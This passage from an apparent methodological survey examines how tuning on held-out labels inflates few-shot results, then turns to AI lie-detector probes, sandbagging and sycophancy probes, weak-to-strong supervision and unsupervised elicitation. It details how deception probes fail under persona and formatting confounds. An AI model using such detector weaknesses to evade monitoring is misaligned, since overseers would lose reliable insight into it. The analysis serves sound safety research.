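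$$\mathrm{CV}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}_i\big(\{1,\dots,N\}\setminus\{i\}\big),\qquad \mathrm{MDL}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}_i\big(\{1,\dots,i-1\}\big)$$

and the prompt with the lowest score wins. The name MDL comes from data compression: the better a model predicts each label from the earlier ones, the fewer bits it takes to write the labels down. Perez and colleagues used the loss because many prompts would tie on accuracy with only five examples. They also averaged over all 120 orders of the examples, since the order affects a model's answers.

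On average, the prompts chosen by either method scored 5 to 7 percentage points below the best prompt and closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. With the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random pick. A smaller model with a prompt chosen on held-out data often beat a larger model with a prompt chosen using only the five examples. Someone comparing two published scores could therefore think one model is better when its higher score came from extra labels.

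The small average gain was also unreliable. For most model sizes, cross-validation picked a better-than-average prompt only about 56% of the time, and in roughly 27% of cases it lowered accuracy by around 13%. With the largest GPT-3, the prompt it picked did 40% worse than the average prompt 5% of the time. Penalizing prompts whose scores varied a lot did not help, and extra computation soon stopped helping. Even 40 examples brought no consistent improvement, though cost limited that test to models of up to 6.7 billion parameters.

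The shortfall of 5 to 7 points probably overstates the tuning advantage somewhat. Perez and colleagues used oracle selection, picking the best prompt by its accuracy on the same test items used to score it, about 120 per relation, so part of its lead is selection noise. If accuracy is around 30% and the errors of any two prompts have a correlation between 0.5 and 0.8, luck accounts for roughly one to three points of that lead under Hu and Tang's formula. More than half of the shortfall would then probably be a real advantage from extra labels.

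Hyperparameters were no easier to choose than prompts. ADAPET, then the leading few-shot method on the SuperGLUE language benchmark, fine-tunes a model on 32 examples per task. Its developers had used validation examples to decide when to stop training and what share of words to hide during training. Perez and colleagues considered four values for each setting and tried to choose among the 16 combinations using only the 32 examples. Averaged over eight tasks, cross-validation scored 73.0 and MDL 73.4, while a random combination scored 73.9 and the best one 77.2. Doing without the validation examples lowered performance by 2 to 10%, depending on the task. ADAPET's average fell below the published scores of PET (74.1) and iPET (76.8), two older methods it had seemed to beat. This change in ranking is less certain than the drop in ADAPET's performance, because extra labels may have raised the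 older methods' scores too.

### Combining prompts and splitting the data better

Schick and Schütze, who developed PET, replied the same year in *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts* (2021), arguing that a user does not need to find the best prompt. The user writes several prompts that turn each input into a fill-in-the-blank question, and PET trains one model per prompt on the labelled examples. Together, these models label a larger pool of unlabelled texts, and a final classifier learns from those labels.

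PET was tested on news articles, Yelp reviews and user questions, with 10 or 100 labelled examples and 23 hand-written prompts per task. The final classifier consistently beat even the best single prompt. Four prompts did almost as well as all 23, and adding prompts made of random words did little harm even when they outnumbered the good ones. Among the hyperparameters, only the learning rate mattered much, and the same two values worked best on all three tasks.

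Then they ran PET on RAFT, a benchmark of 11 practical classification tasks with 50 labelled examples each and private test labels. PET averaged 69.6, compared with 62.7 for GPT-3 and 73.5 for people without special training. *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022) reports that a later method, T-Few, reached 75.8 with the benchmark's standard prompts and was the first to pass the human baseline.

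The RAFT result shows that a method can do well without tuning on the task's own labels, but not that PET needed only 50 examples. Schick and Schütze wrote their RAFT prompts as questions because questions had done best on three earlier tasks, and they kept most of the default settings they had tested there. This is closer to what Perez and colleagues call multi-distribution few-shot learning. PET also learned from RAFT's unlabelled test inputs, as the rules allowed. Most users could probably do without such inputs, since machine-written texts worked nearly as well as real unlabelled ones in almost every case in the earlier experiments. But a user with a new task and 50 examples still has no good way to know how accurate the classifier will be.

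In *FewNLU*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2021) were more wary of default settings, because people had chosen them after seeing earlier test results. A fixed setting can therefore carry information about the test set even if nobody tunes it again. To choose settings with few labels, they settled on dividing the examples at random into training and validation halves, repeating this several times and averaging the scores. With 64 labelled examples and four repeats, each run trains on 32 and validates on 32, whereas fourfold cross-validation trains on 48 and validates on 16.

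The repeated random splits predicted test performance best, with an average rank correlation between validation and test scores of 0.72 over seven tasks, compared with 0.44 for cross-validation and 0.37 for MDL. But the settings they chose had only slightly higher test scores, averaging 79.0, compared with 78.7 for cross-validation and 77.0 for MDL. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, cross-validation's ranking had no correlation with the test ranking, but the settings it chose scored as well as those chosen using the random splits. Several settings were probably about equally good, so picking the wrong one made little difference to the test score.

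Zheng and colleagues used their procedure to retest six published methods. On COPA, a small test of cause and effect, all six scored below their published results, with PET falling from 95.0 to 81.8. They describe a similar overestimate on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, but there three methods scored lower and three scored higher. The retests differed from the original experiments in other ways besides how people chose the settings, so leakage may not explain all of the drop.

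### How much wording matters for current models

The tuning advantage from choosing a prompt can't exceed the real differences between prompts. For older chat models, those differences looked very large. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), which reviews this research, cites a gap of 45 percentage points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat. It also cites evidence that training models to follow instructions raises the average score but leaves most of the sensitivity to wording.

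Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, traced much of this spread to grading. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 different prompt templates. Automatic scoring of multiple-choice tests usually compares the probabilities a model assigns to the options and ignores what the model would write. Under this method, Gemma-2, a small open model, scored from 25% to 90% on one science test depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote out its answers and a second model judged whether they were correct, the standard deviation fell to half a point. Strict rules for reading answers may also have widened the 2021 gaps, since LAMA accepted only the single most likely word.

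Wording still changed many individual answers. In a manual check of 50 questions per benchmark, 73% of questions overall were either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12, but only 52% were on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Changes in opposite directions largely cancel out in the average, so they barely affect the score on a large test, but on a small test they produce selection noise. The agreement figures for GPQA suggest that any two templates disagree on roughly 15% of questions. If all 12 templates were equally good, reporting the best score on 100 such questions would overstate performance by about 4.5 points on average.

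Newer models are less sensitive to paraphrasing, but it still affects their scores. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) changed the wording or format of questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the right answers. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and six open models. Their four kinds of change were word-level noise such as typos, extra characters around the prompt, added context such as a persona, and paraphrases. For each kind, they recorded the largest loss relative to the original prompt and the full range of scores. The range minus the largest loss is the most that anyone could have gained over the original prompt by picking the best variant.

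| Model | Largest loss, word-level noise | Largest loss, paraphrases | Largest loss, mean of four kinds | Largest gain, mean of four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 5.7 | 5.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 0.0 | 11.5 | 1.3 |

The losses, in percentage points, are large enough to affect comparisons between models, and a single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases. The gains matter more for leakage, but they are small. Someone who tried all these variants and reported the best one would rarely have beaten the original prompt by much. A search designed to improve scores might still find larger gains, since Romanou and colleagues were trying to disturb the models. The largest loss in each group is somewhat exaggerated because it is the worst of several noisy scores, and the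 best of several scores is exaggerated for the same reason.

A better prompt can barely raise a model's score on a test if the model already answers almost every question correctly. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports results for 1,037 questions from practice versions of the American law school admission test. The researchers tested models with an expert persona, with a fixed answer format and with no special prompt. The scores of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 stayed within two points across these conditions. But frontier models got 97 to 99% right, so a better prompt could hardly have raised their scores. For small models, the researchers could not establish that the prompts were equivalent.

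Using a model as the judge, as Hua and colleagues recommend, adds a second prompt. *JudgeSense* (2026) argues for measuring how much a judge's verdicts depend on the wording of its prompt before relying on the judge. In a very small test in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the same answer under two judge prompts with the same meaning on eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on seven. In Zhang's HarmBench experiment, the judge's instructions changed DeepSeek V3's harmful rate by 24 points, which suggests that the problem can be much larger in safety tests. Checking an answer against a known solution leaves less room for interpretation than deciding whether a reply is harmful.

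There is less evidence on how the wording of safety test questions affects results. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats the results from capability benchmarks as a reason to test safety benchmarks for the same problem, not as proof that the problem exists there. The main change since 2021 is that paraphrasing a clear question affects a strong model's average score less, provided the grader interprets the answer sensibly.

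### Image classifiers that depend on tuning

Researchers who adapt image models have relied on extra labels more openly. Most of this work starts from CLIP, which can classify an image without any training examples by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of a cat". Perez and colleagues noticed in CLIP's published code that its developers had tuned the texts and class names for this "zero-shot" use on the training set of ImageNet, which has 1.28 million labelled images. The developers reported a 5% gain from tuning the texts alone.

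Few-shot methods add a small trainable part, called an adapter, that learns from 1 to 16 labelled images per class. One of them, Tip-Adapter, compares a new image with the stored training images and combines the result with CLIP's text-based guess. A setting controls how much weight each source gets. In *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), Silva-Rodríguez, Hajimiri and colleagues tested how much such methods rely on tuning. They found the best settings for one dataset, using its entire test set, and applied them to another. Their baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier on top of CLIP's image features, which they initialized with CLIP's text descriptions of the classes. With settings from another dataset, leading adapters did up to 21% worse than this probe. They beat it consistently only when tuned for each dataset.

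With fixed settings and 16 images per class, Tip-Adapter averaged 64.6% over 11 datasets, while the probe reached 74.4%. Another adapter, TaskRes, matched the probe, so the result does not apply to every adapter. The comparison also depends on which fixed settings each method gets, since a poor default can make a good method look bad. A later study suggests that poor defaults are not the whole explanation for Tip-Adapter's lower score, because it still fell behind linear probes when researchers tuned it directly on the test set.

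Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues then improved the probe with a penalty that keeps each class close to its text description. The strength of such a penalty is normally tuned, but their version, CLAP, sets it for each class to the average confidence with which unadapted CLIP classifies that class's training images correctly. This raised average accuracy from 61.3% to 62.8% with one image per class, but by only 0.2 points with 16.

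They also made the comparison that Perez and colleagues had asked for, giving every method the same total number of labels. Some earlier methods used up to four validation images per class on top of the training images. When the plain probe could train on those extra images instead, it beat all of these methods with one, two or four training images per class. With 16, the extra images were more useful for validation, and the best method that used them that way scored 77.1%, compared with 75.0% for the probe.

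A validation set can be much larger than the training set. In *Making the Most of What You Have*, Zhang, Miech and colleagues (2023) adapted Flamingo-3B, a model that generates text from images and text, to ImageNet. They trained it on 1 to 15 images per class but describe setting aside 200 per class for validation. Their one-image experiment therefore used 201 labelled images per class in total.

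### Averaging over settings

*Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, which introduces the benchmark FewTrans, gives reasons to doubt that validation can be avoided by finding good settings on other datasets and keeping them fixed. The researchers fine-tuned DINOv2-small, an image model, on ten tasks drawn from the same collection of satellite photos, with one labelled image per class. The tasks had the same classes and differed only in their training images, but the best number of passes through the data ranged from 15 to 40, and the best learning rate for the main network varied by a factor of 25. On one task, accuracy ranged from about 20% to over 60% depending on the settings.

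Some of this shifting is probably noise. When several settings are nearly tied, chance decides which one comes first, and it matters little which one is chosen. Averages over 50 tasks are more informative. On the satellite photos, nine settings ranged from 42.5% to 71.0%, so a bad choice lowered the score a lot. On photos of aircraft, they all scored between 60.5% and 61.9%, so the choice barely mattered. Someone starting on a new dataset would not know how much the choice matters there.

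Cross-validation is a weak remedy with so little data. With one image per class, there is nothing to hold out. With five images per class, fivefold cross-validation trains on four, and the best settings for four images may not be the best for five. The researchers found that cross-validation did worse than the settings that worked best on average for a dataset, especially with few images.

FewTrans therefore trains a classifier under each of a range of learning rates and training lengths and combines their predictions, rather than choosing one setting. It calls this a hyperparameter ensemble. On the satellite photos, the ensemble reached 70.7%, almost as high as the best single setting (71.0%) and far above the average across settings (60.0%). On the aircraft photos, it reached 63.3%, higher than any single setting. PET does something similar with prompts. In both cases, averaging over many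 options does about as well as using the best one, without needing labels to identify it.

Someone still has to choose the range of settings to include in the ensemble. If they choose it after seeing which values do well on the test datasets, information about those datasets leaks into the evaluation again, though less than when they pick one value for each dataset. The score also applies only to the ensemble, so a team that can run only one classifier still faces the original problem of choosing its settings.

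### A setting that the training images can choose

Some settings can be chosen well from the training examples themselves. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is*, studied methods that represent each class $c$ by a mixture of two points in CLIP's feature space. One is $\hat\mu_c$, the average of the $K$ labelled images of the class, and the other is $t_c$, CLIP's representation of the class's text description:

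$$p_c(\lambda)=\lambda\,\hat\mu_c+(1-\lambda)\,t_c$$

The method assigns a new image to the class whose mixture of labelled images and text it most resembles. The blending ratio $\lambda$ sets how much weight the labelled images get relative to the text. Many researchers have tuned settings of this kind on held-out labels, and the original Tip-Adapter work tuned its two settings on the test set.

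Li and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by leave-one-out instead. For each training image $x_i$, they removed it from the average of its class, which leaves $(K\hat\mu_c-x_i)/(K-1)$, and checked whether the mixture still put the image in the right class. They tried 101 values of $\lambda$ and kept the one that classified the most training images correctly. The test covered ten datasets, five image models and up to 16 images per class. On average, the classifiers' accuracy was within 0.9 points of what the best $\lambda$ for the test set would have given.

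This works partly because only one number has to be set, and 100 classes with four images each give 400 leave-one-out results for setting it. The accuracy curve is also fairly flat around its peak, so although the chosen ratio was off by 0.12 on average, more than a tenth of the whole scale, the error lowered accuracy by less than one point. Unless $K$ is very small, removing one image from a class barely changes the class average, so the ratio is chosen on nearly the same problem that the final classifier has to solve.

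The method cannot be used with one image per class, because removing that image leaves none. With ten classes and two images each, it is noisy because it relies on only 20 results. Giving each class its own ratio adds to the noise, because each ratio then depends on only $K$ images, and this version did worse than a single ratio everywhere Li and colleagues tried it. They also fitted separate ratios directly to the test labels, which gained 1.5 points over the best single ratio on those labels, but this gain was mostly selection noise. When they fitted the ratios on one half of the test images and scored them on the other half, the separate ratios did 0.5 points worse, though the uncertainty in that figure includes zero.

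For a more complicated method, the few labels were less adequate. GDA models the spread of the image features as well as their average, and it has its own weight for mixing image evidence with CLIP's text-based guess. Li and colleagues compared three ways of setting that weight, with these average accuracies in percent:

| Labelled images per class | Fixed default weight | Leave-one-out on the training images | Separate validation labels |
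|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.8 | 64.6 | 70.2 |
| 4 | 69.0 | 70.8 | 73.8 |
| 8 | 75.7 | 75.7 | 76.8 |
| 16 | 79.2 | 79.0 | 79.5 |

With two images per class, leave-one-out recovers about half of the gain from tuning on validation labels, and tuning on those labels still scores 5.6 points higher. With 16 images per class, the difference is only half a point, but leave-one-out isn't the reason, since the default does just as well.

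Setting a hyperparameter by formula is not necessarily safer than searching for it. Li and colleagues derived the ratio that brings each mixture as close as possible, on average, to the true centre of its class. The formula needs no validation data and gives almost the same value every time. But its accuracy was 8.5 points below that of the best ratio, because it set $\lambda$ to 0.96 on average when the most accurate value averaged 0.33. CLIP places images and texts in different regions of its feature space. The formula treats this distance as an error in the texts, although most of it is the same for every class and so has little effect on which class is predicted.

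The choice of method mattered more than the ratio. CLAP, a linear probe that uses no validation data, beat the mixture with the best possible ratio by 1.9 points on average, and LP++, another linear probe, beat it by 1.5. Researchers who tuned the ratio on test labels gained less than a point and made their few-shot claim false. A simpler classifier could have improved their results more while keeping the claim true.

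### When a few examples are enough

"Few-shot" can refer to very different numbers of labels. The image researchers count examples per class, so a four-shot test on ImageNet's 1,000 classes uses 4,000 labelled images. Perez and colleagues had five examples in total for each relation. This difference makes it less surprising that leave-one-out could set a blending ratio while cross-validation struggled to choose a prompt.

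The chance of picking the better prompt depends on the number of labelled examples. Suppose one prompt is truly 5 points more accurate than another, and the two disagree on 15% of items. An evaluator who picks the prompt that gets more examples right, and flips a coin if they tie, will find the better one 59% of the time with five examples, nearly 80% with 40, and more than 99% with 400. In practice, Perez and colleagues saw no clear improvement up to 40 examples, possibly because prompts differ less once the model has seen many solved examples. That would make the better prompt harder to find but also less important.

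Large differences between settings take fewer labels to detect. If some learning rates make training collapse, as on the satellite photos, a few examples may be enough to rule them out. Schick and Schütze could catch some failed runs with no extra labels, by checking whether the classifier gave the same answer to every input or got most of its own training examples wrong. Telling the good settings apart takes far more data, but there is little to gain from it if they perform almost equally well.

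The difficult cases are in between, where the options differ by several points but there are too few labels to tell which is better. With 16 labelled requests, the detector team from the first section would pick the better of the two prompts described above 69% of the time, and choosing among ten prompts and 32 layers would be much harder. If the team wants to keep claiming that it used 16 examples, it would do better to combine several prompts and layers, or to use a method with almost no settings to choose.

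## Lie detectors and other safety methods that claim to need few or no labels

Trustworthy examples of strategic deception are scarce, so many teams train a lie detector on material that is easier to produce, or without any labels, and hope it will work on real deception. Such a method has supposedly learned from no examples of the behaviour it targets, which is a stronger claim than "16 examples". But somebody still has to choose its settings, and usually the only way to find out which settings work is to test them on a labelled set of lies.

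### Building a probe from two instructions

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published a popular recipe in 2025 that needs only a pair of instructions and a list of simple facts. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, followed it with Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. The recipe leaves a choice open at almost every step:

1. Write an honest and a dishonest instruction, such as "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and the same sentence with "deceptive". The wording is up to the researcher.
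2. Take about 200 short statements, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". Insert each one as the model's reply twice, once under each instruction.
3. Record the model's activations while it processes the reply. The researcher picks the layer.
4. Drop the last five tokens (words or pieces of words), so that the recording stops before the statement turns out true or false, and average over the rest. Other selections of tokens are possible.
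5. Fit a logistic regression that tells the two instructions apart. It yields a direction in the activations, with "dishonest" at one end. On other material the same end may turn out to mean "honest", and the researcher may then reverse the sign.
6. Set a threshold above which a reply counts as a lie.

Write $h_{\ell,t}$ for the activations at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, $T$ for the tokens kept and $w$ for the direction. Leaving out a constant, the detector's score for a reply is

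$$s=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}w^{\top}h_{\ell,t}$$

and the detector flags the reply if $s$ exceeds the threshold $\tau$. The wording of the instructions enters through $w$. Nobody has to label a single lie, since the researcher knows which instruction went with which copy of the statement.

Most papers avoid choosing $\tau$ by reporting AUROC. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) explain that no threshold is comparable across types of probe, or between familiar and unfamiliar data. That is a good reason to report AUROC in a research paper, but anyone who deploys the detector still needs a threshold and labelled data to set it well.

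### How much the wording matters

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of instructions, statements, layers and tokens, then measured how much of the variance in AUROC came from each choice. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variance, the layer 2.7%, the statements 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%. On the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, wording explained 71.0%.

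These shares depend on which options were compared. The comparison included dozens of instruction pairs but only three layers (20, 25 and 31), so it was unlikely to include a worse layer. The small share for tokens may also not hold for other behaviours. When Bajwa and Poesio built probes for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), reading only the last token worked best, with an AUROC of 0.879 on new questions, and averaging over tokens worked worst. For high-stakes conversations, the order was reversed. They attribute this to the data, because their sycophantic replies differ from the candid ones mostly in the final word, whereas evidence that a situation is serious can appear anywhere in the text.

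Because wording mattered so much, Natarajan and colleagues looked for better instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 16 instruction pairs for specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and forgery, seven control pairs for jokes, role-play and the like, and 34 pairs that varied only the phrasing. The researchers tested the resulting probes on ten datasets of Gemma's own replies, five of them from MASK. The average AUROC was 0.689 with the standard instructions.

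They then selected probes in two ways. To find a single probe for general use, they set aside 150 labelled replies, 50 from each of three of the ten datasets, and kept the probe that did best on those. It averaged 0.721, a gain of 0.032. They also ran every deception-specific probe on each test dataset and reported the best one for that dataset. This is oracle selection, as they acknowledge, and the best scores averaged 0.797, a gain of 0.108.

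Even the smaller gain depended on labels from three of the ten test datasets, though not from the replies used for testing. One of the three, AI Liar, appears to have only 54 replies. Setting aside 50 would leave four for the evaluation, unless the researchers generated more.

The difference of 0.076 between the two gains comes mostly from tuning advantage, meaning that some instructions suit a particular dataset better, and from selection noise. On a dataset of about 200 replies, an AUROC near 0.65 has a standard error of roughly 0.04, so the best of 16 equally good probes would score 0.03 to 0.05 too high if their errors had a correlation between 0.5 and 0.8. The probes were not equally good, so selection noise probably contributed less than that. The two searches may also have covered different candidates, because the paper describes the general probe as the best one "without using taxonomy".

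A further experiment suggests that much of the difference is real. Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half at random, picked the best deception-specific probe on one half and ranked all 16 on the other. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6% expected by chance. But the results varied widely between datasets. On one MASK set, in which the model has to stand by an earlier lie, the best probe had raised AUROC from 0.565 to 0.727, yet the rankings on the two halves correlated at only 0.20. Either luck produced much of that gain, or many of the probes beat the standard one by similar amounts. We can't tell which from the rankings, but the chosen probe's average AUROC on the second half would measure the gain without the luck involved in picking the best of 16.

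### Choosing the instructions in advance

Natarajan and colleagues argue that an organisation could get most of the larger gain without labels if it knew which kind of deception it was worried about. It would write instructions about that kind, such as concealment if it feared hidden capabilities or forgery if it feared invented evidence. They tested this by having a model produce honest and deceptive replies for each of the 16 kinds, using new wording. The probe trained for a given kind beat the standard probe in 12 of 16 cases and ranked among the top three in eight cases, compared with three cases expected by chance.

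This supports the idea, but not the claim that the whole 0.108 is achievable. The researchers created the replies by telling the model to deceive in the named way, so they built in the match between probe and data. Many probes also scored highly on the same datasets, which the researchers take as a sign that the probes share a general signal of deceptive intent. On the real datasets, instructions about concealment worked well for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), and instructions about giving convenient answers worked best for one set of lies under pressure. Both pairings make sense in hindsight, but a more convincing test would have someone read a description of each real dataset and choose an instruction before seeing the scores.

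### Layers that training data cannot rank

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the choice of layer can have a much larger effect than Natarajan's 2.7%. They asked three models the same factual questions twice, once as the usual assistant and once in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They used the resulting 8,916 answers to test whether a probe can rank true answers above false ones when the model is playing a role.

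For most probes, they chose the earliest layer with the highest AUROC on held-out parts of the probe's own training data. This method uses no labelled lies from elsewhere. For a probe built from honest and dishonest instructions, this method gave layer 4 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, and AUROC on the persona answers was only 0.645. They then used a labelled set of role-play lies to choose the layer, as the probe's original developers had done, which gave layer 22 and an AUROC of 0.862.

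The probe's training data were probably too easy to help choose a layer. The two copies of each statement differ only in the instruction, so even an early layer may carry enough trace of the word "dishonest" to separate them almost perfectly. If many layers reach the top score, the rule takes the earliest. Bajwa and Poesio found a similar ceiling with a smaller Llama model, where every layer from 11 to 20 scored at least 0.996 on the training data. They chose layer 12, and three of their five probes separated held-out facts perfectly, but none exceeded 0.706 on a role-play dataset in which the honest and deceptive answers differ. Choosing the layer on training data cannot bias the test scores, as they point out, but it gives little idea of which layer will work on real lies.

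Labelled role-play lies apparently helped to find a layer, layer 22, that is good at recognizing role-play. This makes using them look like the better method on a role-play test, but the layer is not much use for catching lies. In the persona data, every true answer came with a plain assistant prompt and every false one with a persona prompt, so a probe could score perfectly just by detecting the persona. Von Klinski and colleagues removed this clue by placing both answers under the persona prompt. Layer 4 then scored 0.472 and layer 22 scored 0.438, both slightly worse than guessing.

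Von Klinski and colleagues also built a probe that reached 0.976 with the shared prompt. They trained it partly on questions where the model was told to give the wrong answer, so that following instructions no longer coincided with telling the truth. They added these questions because of weaknesses they had found in earlier probes, so the persona answers are probably not an independent test of the new probe. Its scores stayed above 0.9 on two other models, but those models answered the same kinds of questions.

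### What one bit can do

The smallest probe in the comparison is built from a single question, "Are you being deceptive?". Its developers, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, subtracted the activations for the answer "No" from those for "Yes". According to von Klinski and colleagues, the developers then reversed the resulting direction because of their empirical results, so the "No" end indicates deception, although one would expect the "Yes" end to do so. The probe therefore depends on whatever labelled data led to the reversal, as well as on the one pair of answers.

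The sign that worked on the developers' data did not work on all the later tests. Von Klinski and colleagues ran the probe on the persona answers and on three tests in which the false answer has some other property that probes may mistake for truth. In one, the false answer is in the required kind of brackets and the true answer is not. The table gives the AUROC for ranking true answers above false ones, and what it would have been with the sign reversed.

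| Test | Developers' sign | Opposite sign |
|---|---|---|
| Persona answers, each under its own prompt | 0.196 | 0.804 |
| Persona answers, both under the persona prompt | 0.655 | 0.345 |
| False answer is the more likely one | 0.643 | 0.357 |
| False answer matches the persona's belief | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| False answer follows the formatting instruction | 0.956 | 0.044 |
| Average | 0.49 | 0.51 |

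With either sign fixed in advance, the probe does no better than guessing on average. Someone who used the labels to choose the sign separately for each test would report an average AUROC of 0.81. Choosing the sign adds little for a probe with no signal, but this probe has a strong signal for something other than truth, so the choice can raise its AUROC from 0.196 to 0.804. Almost none of that gain is luck, so the reversed probe would do about as well on fresh answers from the same personas, and a sealed test set of the same kind would not expose the problem.

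The sign also affects the interpretation of Natarajan's largest gain. On MASK's questions about known facts, the standard probe scored 0.374 and the best deception-specific probe scored 0.697. Reversing the standard probe's sign would have raised its score to 0.626, achieving more than three quarters of that gain without any new instructions. But knowing that this dataset needed the opposite sign would have required labels.

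### Learning from a weaker model

Another approach replaces trusted labels with unreliable ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) studied this as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a large model on those imperfect labels, a method called weak-to-strong supervision. They tested whether the large model, the student, merely copies the small model's mistakes or outperforms it.

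To measure this, they also fine-tuned the large model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor gets 60% right, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, PGR is 0.5. Small changes in accuracy look large on this scale. One extra point of student accuracy adds 0.05 to PGR in this example, and would add 0.2 if the supervisor and ceiling were only five points apart. Later papers such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) use the same ratio, and AI agents have since searched for methods that raise it.

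Calculating PGR requires correct labels. This is fine if the labels are used only to measure the result, but in several places they could also influence the method.

One way correct labels can leak in is through the choice of when to stop training. With a much weaker supervisor, the student often improves at first and then starts to learn the supervisor's errors. For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues stopped training according to accuracy on held-out weak labels, which a user without correct labels could also do. They also tried stopping at the best point according to the correct test labels, which they called "cheating". On the language tasks, this raised PGR by 15 points compared with the end of training and by 10 points compared with stopping by weak labels. On reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, it added about 5 points. They say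 this is not a valid method and note that noise makes the best accuracy slightly too high.

Whether a student outperforms its supervisor can depend on when training stops. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves, for a simplified model with plenty of data, that a student can do so if training stops early. In experiments in the same setting, the student's accuracy often fell with further training, sometimes to the supervisor's level or below. A researcher who reported only the highest accuracy during such a run would therefore report weak-to-strong generalization even if the fully trained student was no more accurate than its supervisor.

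Burns and colleagues also used correct labels to tune hyperparameters, but only on smaller models and on eight of their 22 language datasets. In a footnote, they say they checked results against correct labels many times during development, but held out GPT-4 (their largest model) and about half the language tasks throughout. This is better practice than in most few-shot papers. However, their best-known result is a median over all 22 datasets, including those used for tuning. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, adding a loss term that reinforces the student's own confident predictions raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. A median over only the held-out datasets would be better evidence.

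A user with a new task and no correct labels would not know which method to pick. The confidence term helped most on language tasks with a large gap between the models, but slightly hurt smaller students. Passing labels up through a chain of intermediate models helped on chess puzzles, but helped little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. For reward modelling, the best approach was to first train the student on the text of the replies without the preference labels. Burns and colleagues' summary figure shows the best method for each kind of task, and they say that none works everywhere.

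Labels also helped shape the datasets. If one class made up more than 55% of a dataset, Burns and colleagues dropped examples from it until the classes were equal. They also assume, in their confidence term, that half the examples in each training batch are positive. They report that this assumption made little difference in most cases but helped significantly in a few. In a real application, nobody could balance the examples or be sure that half were positive without knowing the answers.

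### Methods with no labels at all

Unsupervised elicitation leaves out the weak supervisor as well. It tries to bring out what a model already knows about a task by looking for patterns in the model's own activations or predictions. The best-known method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), takes a claim and adds "Yes" to one copy and "No" to the other. A probe assigns each copy a probability of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$, and training minimizes

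$$(p^+ + p^- - 1)^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for opposite claims, and the second is small if the probe is confident. The formula doesn't use correct answers, so it can't determine whether a high probe output means true or false. A probe for any other property that cleanly separates the two claims in each pair, such as whether a character in the prompt agrees with the claim, would also make both terms small.

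Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, proposed a different method, internal coherence maximization (ICM). It searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others, then fine-tunes the model on those labels. The labels must also follow simple rules, such as that two different answers to a maths problem cannot both be right. In judging solutions to school maths problems, ICM reached 77.0%, compared with 78.1% for training on correct labels. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it reached 90.9%, compared with 92.0%.

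The researchers thought this seemed too good to be true. They copied the data into a new file without the labels and ran ICM again, and one of them repeated the work with separate code. These checks rule out accidental training on the answers, but not choices made after seeing the accuracy. There seem to have been few such choices. ICM has a weight that balances predictability against the logical rules, and Wen and colleagues sometimes lowered this weight when the search was too slow, without using validation data. They also found that starting from eight random labels worked better than starting from none or labelling everything at once, and they may have needed correct labels to learn this.

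The comparison between ICM and CCS used labels to choose the best layer and the better sign for CCS on each task. CCS still reached only 67% on the maths problems and 63% on TruthfulQA. Choosing them this way could only have helped CCS, so it makes ICM's lead more believable.

ICM can find only concepts that the model already treats as important. Wen and colleagues asked for the better poem without revealing that they preferred poems that mention the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing.

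### Datasets that suit the method

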